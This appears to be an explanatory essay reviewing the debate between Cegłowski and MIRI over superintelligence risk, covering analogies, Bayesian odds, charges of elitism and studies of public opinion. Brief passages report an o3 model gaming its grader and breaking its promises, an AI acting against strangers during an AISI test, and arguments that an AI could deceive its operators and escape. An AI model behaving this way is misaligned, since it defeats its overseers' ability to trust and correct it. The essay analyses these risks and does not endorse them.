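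In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before releasing one. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American bomb project. A clear benefit of the proposal is that companies would have to state their assumptions, which others could then challenge.

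The result would depend heavily on those assumptions. Suppose a company decides that it would lose control only if its model acquired a dangerous goal, passed the safety tests anyway and then defeated the remaining safeguards. The total probability is one in a thousand if each step has a 10% chance given the ones before it, and one in eight if each has a 50% chance. The company might also choose 10% for each step by considering the steps separately. If a model with a dangerous goal would probably get through the other two steps as well, the true figure could be close to 10%. Physicists had measurements and known laws to limit their inputs, but AI companies have far fewer of either.

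Cegłowski also uses the bomb project to illustrate distraction. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to physicists so absorbed in whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. The history does not support him, because the real physicists checked that risk and still had time to build the bomb. MIRI expects attention to one AI danger to draw attention to related ones, though it offers no evidence that this happens.

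### Logic, string theory and the reach of experiment

Cegłowski compares the attempt to give a machine a precise set of values with the early twentieth-century attempt to put mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he says ended in disaster. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic and listable by a machine, it leaves some arithmetical statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody has proved a similar theorem about human values, so the analogy does not show that the attempt to specify them will fail. The logicians' failed project was also productive, and modern proof-checking software descends from it. Gödel's result does matter for a narrower goal, because a machine that tried to prove its successor trustworthy, using the same axioms for both, would run into the same kind of limit.

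Cegłowski also calls the fear of AI "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about but cannot be tested by experiment. String theory describes matter at scales too small for existing particle accelerators to probe. MIRI accepts that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", and tries to limit it by stating ideas precisely enough for others to refute. For example, its researchers ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, because the answer is then simple enough to write on a whiteboard and criticise.

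The comparison was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because several parts of the argument have become testable:

- Researchers can check whether training gives a model motives that its developers did not intend, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.
- They can measure whether AI speeds up AI research, as METR did at Anthropic.
- They can observe whether thousands of copies work well together, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem.
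- They can test whether a program without a body can act against strangers through the internet, which happened by accident in AISI's test.

The results so far mostly favour the people who were worried, but none supports doubling times as short as MIRI predicted.

Nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do if it were able to take control. MIRI argues that people must rely more on theory as the stakes of an experiment rise, because a failed sandcastle does no harm, a failed aeroplane can kill the test pilot, and a failed test of an existential danger could kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

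This complaint is strongest against the final step of the argument. It would also apply to the earlier steps if defenders counted a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of deceit. They can avoid this by saying in advance which results would reassure them, such as a weaker tendency to please graders as models become more capable.

### Flight and the nuclear chain reaction

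MIRI uses the Wright brothers to argue that people cannot judge a technology from the psychology of its believers. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason lost. A sensible gambler would have studied the engineering. The example supports only that modest conclusion, since studying the engineering would also have shown that many other inventors' machines could not fly. The Wrights could also settle the matter by flying, and a crash would have harmed few people besides themselves.

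Papert had used the same episode to explain how to recognise progress. The flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds, which was unimpressive as transport. Most onlookers could not see one of the Wrights' great contributions, which was to give up on an aeroplane that would stay stable by itself and build an unstable one that a pilot could control. By analogy, an AI system that performs poorly in a demonstration may or may not contain an important advance, and only someone who understands the design can tell.

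MIRI answers Cegłowski's complaint that people who fear AI behave badly by pointing to Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. MIRI says nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on how impressive they found Szilárd's temperament. The analogy holds because the danger of a chain reaction does not depend on the character of the person who predicts it, and neither does the danger of a misaligned machine. However, other physicists could soon check Szilárd's idea in a laboratory. When outsiders cannot check a claim, they have more reason to ask how far they can trust the people making it.

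### Claims that AI is inevitable

Many forecasts of superintelligence also contain a hidden analogy from the past to the future. Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the history of such forecasts in *Making AI Inevitable*. In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and derived from this a general law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

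The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, following an S-curve. But he argues that a new technology always takes over from the last, so overall progress stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that overall progress will level off too. Modis's own method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

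Both men assume that whatever produced the past curve will continue to operate. The curve alone cannot show that it will, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Doubling continues only while people can keep removing the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which obstacles grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence against assuming that innovations will outpace obstacles.

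Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely philosophical. They argue that it depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether progress will keep accelerating, and that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions. Their position was stronger when they wrote in January 2025 than it is now. METR's later measurement bears directly on whether progress is accelerating, although it cannot show how long the acceleration will last. Their criticism of surveys remains useful. Bostrom used polls of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, but only 31% of the people invited to the main poll replied, and those who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to answer.

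They also point out that belief in a forecast about AI can help make it come true, whereas no physicist's opinion could change whether nitrogen would burn. This difference affects every comparison with physics or chemistry. Companies and governments that believe superintelligence is inevitable have a reason to build it before their rivals do, and the resulting race makes it more likely to arrive. Fisher and Severini therefore think that recognising how uncertain the forecast is would give governments and companies more room to choose how AI develops.

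## Comparisons with religion and the weight of outward signs

Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence has the form of a religion, and that people should be wary of it even if they cannot find a mistake in the arguments.

### The likeness to a religion

On Idle Words, Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine building a being with all the attributes of God, which lets even committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith. The machine would be all-powerful and all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how carefully its programmers worked. In his account, believers also hold that everybody must act now because the fate of the world is at stake, and that the cause needs money.

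He also lists four ways a superintelligence might offer immortality. It could invent medicine that keeps bodies young, or scan brains, including those of the dead, into a computer. It could reconstruct dead people from recordings and other people's memories. And if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it might agree to restore people from a backup.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He studied popular science writing by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, and found a pattern also seen in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel out of place in the present world and expect a new one, where they will live forever in purified bodies. In the modern version, minds escape from biology into machines.

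Geraci's comparison fits people who hope for superintelligence better than people who fear it. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the change, but someone who thinks a misaligned machine will kill everyone expects no salvation. Cegłowski could answer that religions often threaten hell as well as promise heaven, and that many people who fear a bad superintelligence expect a good one to bring paradise.

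MIRI accepts that the resemblance to religion is a reason for caution. People have often believed the world was about to change radically, and most of them were wrong and harmed themselves by acting on the belief. But MIRI points out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and only the arguments and results show which of them can. Urgency and requests for money are similarly poor tests, since a campaign to stop an epidemic has both.

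The record of failed prophecies is also less informative about extinction than about other disasters, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. The failures do show that people who announce the end of the world are usually unreliable, since many of them named dates that passed without incident.

### Judging the argument or the speaker

Cegłowski uses the robed visitors to argue that the outside view is needed. He thinks a listener should send them away even if their case for the UFO is irrefutable and they have a brilliant argument for ignoring their appearance.

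Cegłowski supports this with an idea that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls "epistemic learned helplessness". As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, and then found each rebuttal convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such arguments. Cegłowski says he is just as easy to persuade. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

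MIRI agrees that a crankish appearance is evidence against a claim, but holds that it becomes much less informative once the listener has heard the arguments, because appearance is useful mainly as a clue to their quality. A shabby restaurant may serve bad food, but a diner who has already eaten there can judge the meal. MIRI adds that the appearances in this case are respectable anyway, and lists ten established researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

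MIRI's second reply is that people using the outside view would reject every unusual claim, including the true ones. MIRI imagines Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat varieties greatly increased harvests, predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could credibly say the same, so a listener using the outside view would have dismissed him. MIRI thinks such mistakes are acceptable when experiments are cheap, but not when experiments are expensive.

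The Borlaug example leaves out everyone who made a similar promise and failed. A listener who believed every such promise would have been wrong about nearly everyone except Borlaug. Borlaug's doubters could also have changed their minds when they saw the harvests, well before he had saved a billion people.

Neither reply helps a listener who cannot judge the arguments but still has to decide how to vote, where to give money or what career to choose. If a false argument would convince this person as easily as a true one, being convinced is almost no evidence that the argument is true. They do better to ask whether independent experts have checked the claim and whether the people making it have been right before. But refusing to be persuaded is also a decision. It is safest when carrying on as before would do little harm, and people disagree about whether that is the case with AI.

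### An example in odds

Bayes' rule can show how much each kind of evidence should matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener initially gives a strange claim one chance in a thousand of being true, or odds of 1 to 999. The listener then multiplies those odds by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

| Evidence | Ratio | New odds | Probability |
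|---|---|---|---|
| Believers wear robes, which is equally likely either way | 1 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The argument convinces a listener whom 95% of true arguments and 90% of false ones convince | 1.06 | 1.06 to 999 | 0.11% |
| The argument convinces an expert whom 90% of true arguments and 9% of false ones convince | 10 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| A prediction succeeds that was 50 times likelier if the claim is true | 50 | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
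| Two independent predictions of this kind succeed | 2,500 | 2,500 to 999 | 71% |

The first row supports MIRI, which makes the same point with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Mocking their costumes works equally well against both, so it cannot show which is right, whereas pointing out that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. Robes would count against a claim if they were more common among people with false beliefs than among people with true ones, but even if they were twice as common, they would only halve the odds that the claim is true.

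The second row supports Cegłowski. The listener in that row cannot fault the argument but should hardly change their mind, mainly because the starting probability is low. Eloquence does not make up for the lack of a record of success.

Both sides should find the fourth row uncomfortable, because the claim is still about 95% likely to be false after a striking success. The success therefore does not justify certainty. But few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, so a claim that is probably false can still deserve precautions.

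Applying the method to AI requires honest ratios. People who fear misaligned AI would expect Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 came to favour its grader. Many engineers who do not fear superintelligence would have expected it too, since machine-learning systems have long exploited flaws in their scoring. The ratio is therefore above 1 but probably well below 50. Failed predictions must also count, because a person who recorded only the successes of either side could reach almost any probability.

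### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

According to Cegłowski, "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism". He quotes a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of each possible future life as a tear of joy and says the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for 10²³ years. Cegłowski says that such high stakes make it seem irrational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He remembers similar reasoning under communism, where the need to fix the world first was the excuse for the lack of basic comforts.

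If the future could contain 10³⁰ people and a project has one chance in 10¹⁵ of saving them, the project saves an expected 10¹⁵ lives, more than a hundred thousand times the present population of the world. It therefore seems to outweigh any ordinary good, even though nobody can tell a chance of one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁰, or be sure that the project is not equally likely to cause the disaster. Yudkowsky described this problem himself in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging". In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he does not get it.

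The case for taking AI risk seriously does not depend on this kind of multiplication if the probability is large. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and a research programme could reduce that chance to 9.9%. The programme would save an expected eight million lives, not counting future people. If the risk were one in a thousand and the programme again removed a hundredth of it, it would save an expected 80,000 lives. If the risk were one in a billion, it would save an expected less than one life, and only the enormous future populations could justify the expense.

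Cegłowski's charge therefore applies to some arguments for working on AI safety, but not to the main one. The remaining question is whether a figure like one in ten is justified, since large probabilities can be guesses as easily as small ones. His warning about communism also still applies, because people who are sure they are saving the world can neglect those around them whether or not the danger is likely.

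MIRI concedes that it would be surprising to live at such an important time, and says people should start with a low probability that they do. But it notes that such times have occurred, citing the economist Robin Hanson's list of four: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture, and industrialisation. The last two began within roughly the past 120 centuries, so a century chosen at random from that period has about a one in sixty chance of being one in which either began. That probability is low, but ordinary evidence could outweigh it.

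### Beliefs that come with the fear

Cegłowski complains that anyone who accepts the danger must also accept "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", including nanotechnology, the conquest of the galaxy and the idea that we live in a simulation. In his account of the simulation argument, a future historian simulates the Second World War in such detail that the people inside are conscious, and an ethics board forbids switching it off. The simulated people eventually build their own simulations, until simulated worlds greatly outnumber the real one and any given person probably lives in a simulation.

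MIRI answers that such beliefs often occur together because they have similar sources, but a person can hold one without the others. Someone could fear misaligned AI and still think that nanotechnology is unworkable or that settling the galaxy would be a waste. The reply's author personally doubts the simulation hypothesis, partly because the universe appears continuous, or nearly so, and would take too much memory to simulate. The simulation argument also requires simulated people to be conscious, whereas a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

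### Finding the propositions that matter

MIRI's proposal that each side name its cruxes could move the debate past outward signs such as robes. Of the five propositions on MIRI's own list, the one about very short doubling times has the least support, but giving it up would remove only the fastest scenarios. The proposition that a problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it matters more. If high ability required empathy, the machines best able to defeat people would also be reluctant to harm them. The o3 experiments count against relying on such a link, since a capable model often broke its promises to satisfy its grader.

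In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) searched for such propositions on a much larger scale, using language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent people on both sides. Two models separately broke each guest's reasoning into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and a third reconciled the results. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% of them as mutually inconsistent. The figure was 37% for arguments about employment and 26% for arguments about human relationships.

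The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from causal claims and forecasts. The study, first posted in December 2025, also catalogues 143 lines of argument across the three debates, each a chain of causes leading to an outcome. Seventy of them concern existential risk, 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic, and Koçak and colleagues grouped these under five questions.

| Question | Optimistic and pessimistic lines | Most common optimistic line | Most common pessimistic line |
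|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly could decisive capability emerge? | 8 and 5 | No credible path leads to superintelligence soon | Technology outruns human control |
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it? | 12 and 8 | AI has no evolved drive to dominate | A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity |
| Does the risk come from human misuse or from AI acting on its own? | 2 and 7 | People who direct the tools cause the harm | Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control |
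| Would advanced AI protect humanity or replace it? | 7 and 6 | AI solves other threats to survival | AI makes people obsolete |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 9 and 6 | Other catastrophes deserve more attention | Complacency delays safety work |

Only one of the seventy lines is mainly a comparison with religion. Most guests who rejected the danger gave reasons that somebody could investigate. For example, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems available to stop rogue ones. By contrast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In the analysis, seven conflicts between the two men stem from three questions: whether progress will be gradual enough to control, whether good systems could contain bad ones, and whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to a danger that allows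 no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone in the debate, and the number of people who make an argument does not show whether it is true. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that language models had written. The models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated, so the finding about values is less secure than the finding about forecasts.

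Identifying the source of a disagreement does not resolve it. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months but did little to bring their views closer. Their comparison of the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky shows one obstacle. Andreessen calls the argument for danger unfalsifiable religious speculation, while Yudkowsky describes specific steps by which an AI could deceive its operators and escape. The two disagree partly about what counts as evidence, so a new experiment might not change either man's mind.

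## The charge of elitism

Many of Cegłowski's complaints are about the rich and clever people who talk about superintelligence, and academic critics have since developed similar ones. The charge of elitism combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others: that these people are a narrow and wealthy group, that they cast a few clever people as saviours, that they make decisions for everybody without asking, and that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

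Critics make all four claims about people who build advanced AI as well as about people who warn of it.

| Claim | Against people who build AI | Against people who warn of it |
|---|---|---|
| They are a narrow group | Young white men do most of the work | Affluent white men fear the one threat that could reach them |
| They see themselves as saviours | They expect their machine to solve politics | They expect to save humanity from the machine |
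| They decide for everybody | Companies build a technology that could affect all people | A small field defines which futures count as catastrophes |
| They distract from present harm | Talk of safety helps companies avoid accountability | Fear of extinction crowds out concern about discrimination |

Some people who warn about superintelligence also run AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But many others who warn about superintelligence want nobody to build it, so the conduct of AI companies is poor evidence about them.

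### A narrow and wealthy group

In Idle Words, Cegłowski quotes what Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, told President Obama in 2016. Ito worried that a "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core of AI. He said many of them were more comfortable talking to computers than to people and hoped general AI would spare everyone the messy business of politics. Cegłowski uses the remark against people who fear superintelligence, but Ito was describing people who wanted to build it.

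In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 New York Times essay, the researcher Kate Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She said the threats were already here for people who face discrimination.

The most detailed criticism came from two researchers who study existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) defines an elite as a group that has power to make decisions and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By this definition, they call their own field "decidedly elitist". Much of the field's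 money came from a few very rich people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation established by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

None of this shows that the danger is unreal. MIRI's point that Szilárd's temperament had no bearing on whether a chain reaction was possible applies equally to a person's wealth or race. Cremer and Kemp agree that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. But a narrow group may overlook dangers that its members do not face.

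Concern about AI has also spread well beyond the people Crawford described. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The next month, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll in which 64% of US adults, including majorities of both main parties, said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

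The Statement on Superintelligence also attracted a wide range of supporters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. Most are privileged, but they do not share a profession, a political party or a vision of the future.

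The polls are good evidence that the worry is no longer confined to rich technologists, at least in the United States, but not that it is justified. Someone can tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" without having thought much about the subject, and people who think AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their jobs. Prominent people's warnings may also have helped cause the concern, in which case the public's agreement is not independent evidence that the warnings are right.

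### Intelligence, eugenics and the TESCREAL label

The philosopher Stephen Cave's 2017 essay *Intelligence: A History* provides historical background for Crawford's observation. It describes how powerful people have used claims about intelligence to justify their rule, from Plato's philosopher-kings and Aristotle's "natural slaves" to European colonialism and the IQ test. Men who believe their intelligence entitles them to rule therefore have an obvious reason to fear a more intelligent machine.

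Cave's history may explain why some people feared superintelligence before others did. But people whose ancestors lived under colonial rule have just as much reason to fear a more powerful group that claims to know better, whether that group is machines or the people who own them.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

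TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- Transhumanism favours using technology to enhance human abilities.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind.
- Singularitarianism expects people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism, in this context, is a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning.
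- Effective altruism tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's "boosters" and its "doomers" to this bundle. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the argument to race, holding that the bundle relies on eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and that the humanity it promises to liberate in practice excludes Black and other marginalised people.

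In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replies that the label confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people taking part. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that if AI is delayed, people it could have saved will die. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share, but the name would not tell the peasant what either party wanted to do.

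Brennan adds that many people accept one item on the list without the rest, as when an effective altruist worries about advanced AI but has no interest in transhumanism. Torres also objects to thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths. Brennan answers that moral philosophers have always used repugnant cases to test principles, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on these.

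Eugenicists ranked people by a supposedly inherited intelligence and treated those near the top as more valuable. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion does not require such a ranking, and the orthogonality thesis contradicts the idea that greater intelligence brings better values. The history would count against the argument for danger if that argument still depended on the eugenicists' premises. Their belief is closer to the hope Ito described, that a clever enough machine would take over decisions people now make through politics.

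Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history and that many people who fear superintelligence would accept. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. An engineer can check whether a bridge will carry forty tonnes, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no comparable specification.

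### Saviours, non-player characters and imitators

Cegłowski argues on Idle Words that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world treat this as a reason for intelligent people to do so first, which he calls megalomania. He also sees a comic-book ethics in which a few heroes save the universe through technology, and remarks that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, but nobody wants to be Robin. He says some members of the rationalist community call people they consider ineffective "non-player characters", a term for video game characters that no human controls.

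Cegłowski's most original complaint is about what he calls "AI cosplay". He thinks Silicon Valley's believers in superintelligence are themselves working through Bostrom's list of six abilities a machine would need to take over. His example is Altman, who in 2016 ran the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Cegłowski, Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to influence the American election. Cegłowski compares such people to children in a tent who frighten themselves with the shadows from their own torches.

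MIRI agrees that it is dangerous to treat people as pawns or to behave unethically for a supposed greater good, but doubts that people working on alignment do this more than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians. Neither side offers a comparison that could settle the matter. Cegłowski's examples are vivid, but they cover only a few ambitious investors and an unpleasant slang term, which is too little to show how a whole field behaves.

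On heroism, MIRI says it wants many more researchers to work on the problem and does not care who gets the credit. In January 2017, it hoped the work would feel like normal research within ten years. This has partly happened, as the British government employs people to test AI models and organisations such as METR publish measurements with error margins. MIRI also prefers systems with limited tasks, which is the opposite of megalomania.

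The charge has more force against companies that build the technology they fear. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse has made them want to create superintelligence first, rather than stopping them from trying. Anthropic, for example, has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company believes its only rival would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that its own chance would be 10%. If the company enters the race and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk seems to fall to 15%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and the chances rise to 15% for the company and 25% for the rival, the overall risk is 20% again. Entering the race has then not reduced the risk, even if the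 company is right that it is more careful. It may also be wrong about that, because if every company believes it is the most careful, at most one of them can be right.

This objection does not apply to people who think nobody should build a superintelligence. They may still be self-important, but they are not using the danger as a reason to acquire one.

### Decisions that concern everybody

Cremer and Kemp show how a small group's values can enter an apparently technical definition. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that physics allows. This includes a nuclear war that kills everyone, but also a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would probably not put these two futures in the same category.

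Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind the definition the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which holds that people should maximise total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Few people appear to hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90% were men.

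Officials could use an unusual definition to justify emergency powers or dangerous countermeasures. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of which futures are best, and to leave more of the second question to democratic deliberation. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that the approach they criticize suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

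Defenders can reply that the main case for preventing an AI catastrophe does not need Bostrom's definition, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be bad enough. They can also say that small groups often have to begin work on neglected problems, since a majority might never vote to fund it. Both replies are reasonable defences of research, which, like an astronomer's search for asteroids, needs nobody's permission. But plans that could endanger other people, such as pushing an asteroid onto a new course over inhabited countries, do need permission.

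Some proposals from people who fear AI are of the second kind. Yudkowsky has supported an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that governments have made similar calculations since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium on AI research, does not explain how to enforce one without using force. A treaty at least requires governments to agree, and voters can remove some of those governments.

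The developers have no comparable mandate. The polls therefore weaken the claim that only an elite is worried, but they strengthen the complaint about consent. If most Americans think AI is moving too fast and a few companies still set the pace, the public has little means of acting on its opinion. Nor can a poll replace a decision, because respondents do not have to choose between a ban, a licence and a tax, or accept the drawbacks.

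Many of the people who warn about superintelligence agree with the critics of elitism that the public should have a say. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The requirement for public buy-in would apply even if engineers had solved every technical problem.

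Alignment raises the same issue, because a machine that does what its developers intend may not do what anyone else wants. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes about aligning AI with human interests as if those interests were universal and free of conflict. An employer and a trade union, for instance, could both have perfectly obedient AI systems and still want opposite things. Successful alignment would not settle whose instructions the most powerful systems should follow.

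### Attention to present harms

Crawford calls the worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination in workplaces, homes and courts. Cegłowski agrees, and cites a saying about people dying of cholera because everyone was contemplating the infinite instead of fixing the drains. The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

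Cegłowski also thinks belief in superintelligence encourages companies to collect everybody's data, because data makes AI improve. MIRI asks why a person's view of whether smarter-than-human machines will exist should change their view of how to collect data ethically. The incentive Cegłowski describes exists, but it applies to anyone who sells AI products, including people who think superintelligence is impossible.

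MIRI had guessed that attention to one danger of AI would increase attention to others. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the opposite idea, that attention to one danger would reduce attention to others. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 people through the online survey service Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

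Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

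The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, with P-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a P-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

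| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

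Only one of the seven results supports the idea that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, which narrowly missed significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this. The only clearly significant effect was in the direction MIRI predicted, but it was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. In every group in the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

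The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about discrimination, misinformation or lost jobs, but they cannot show what years of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about everything, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

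A separate test suggests that extinction is not an especially effective subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when campaigners describe harms close to everyday life, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce sustained public action. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

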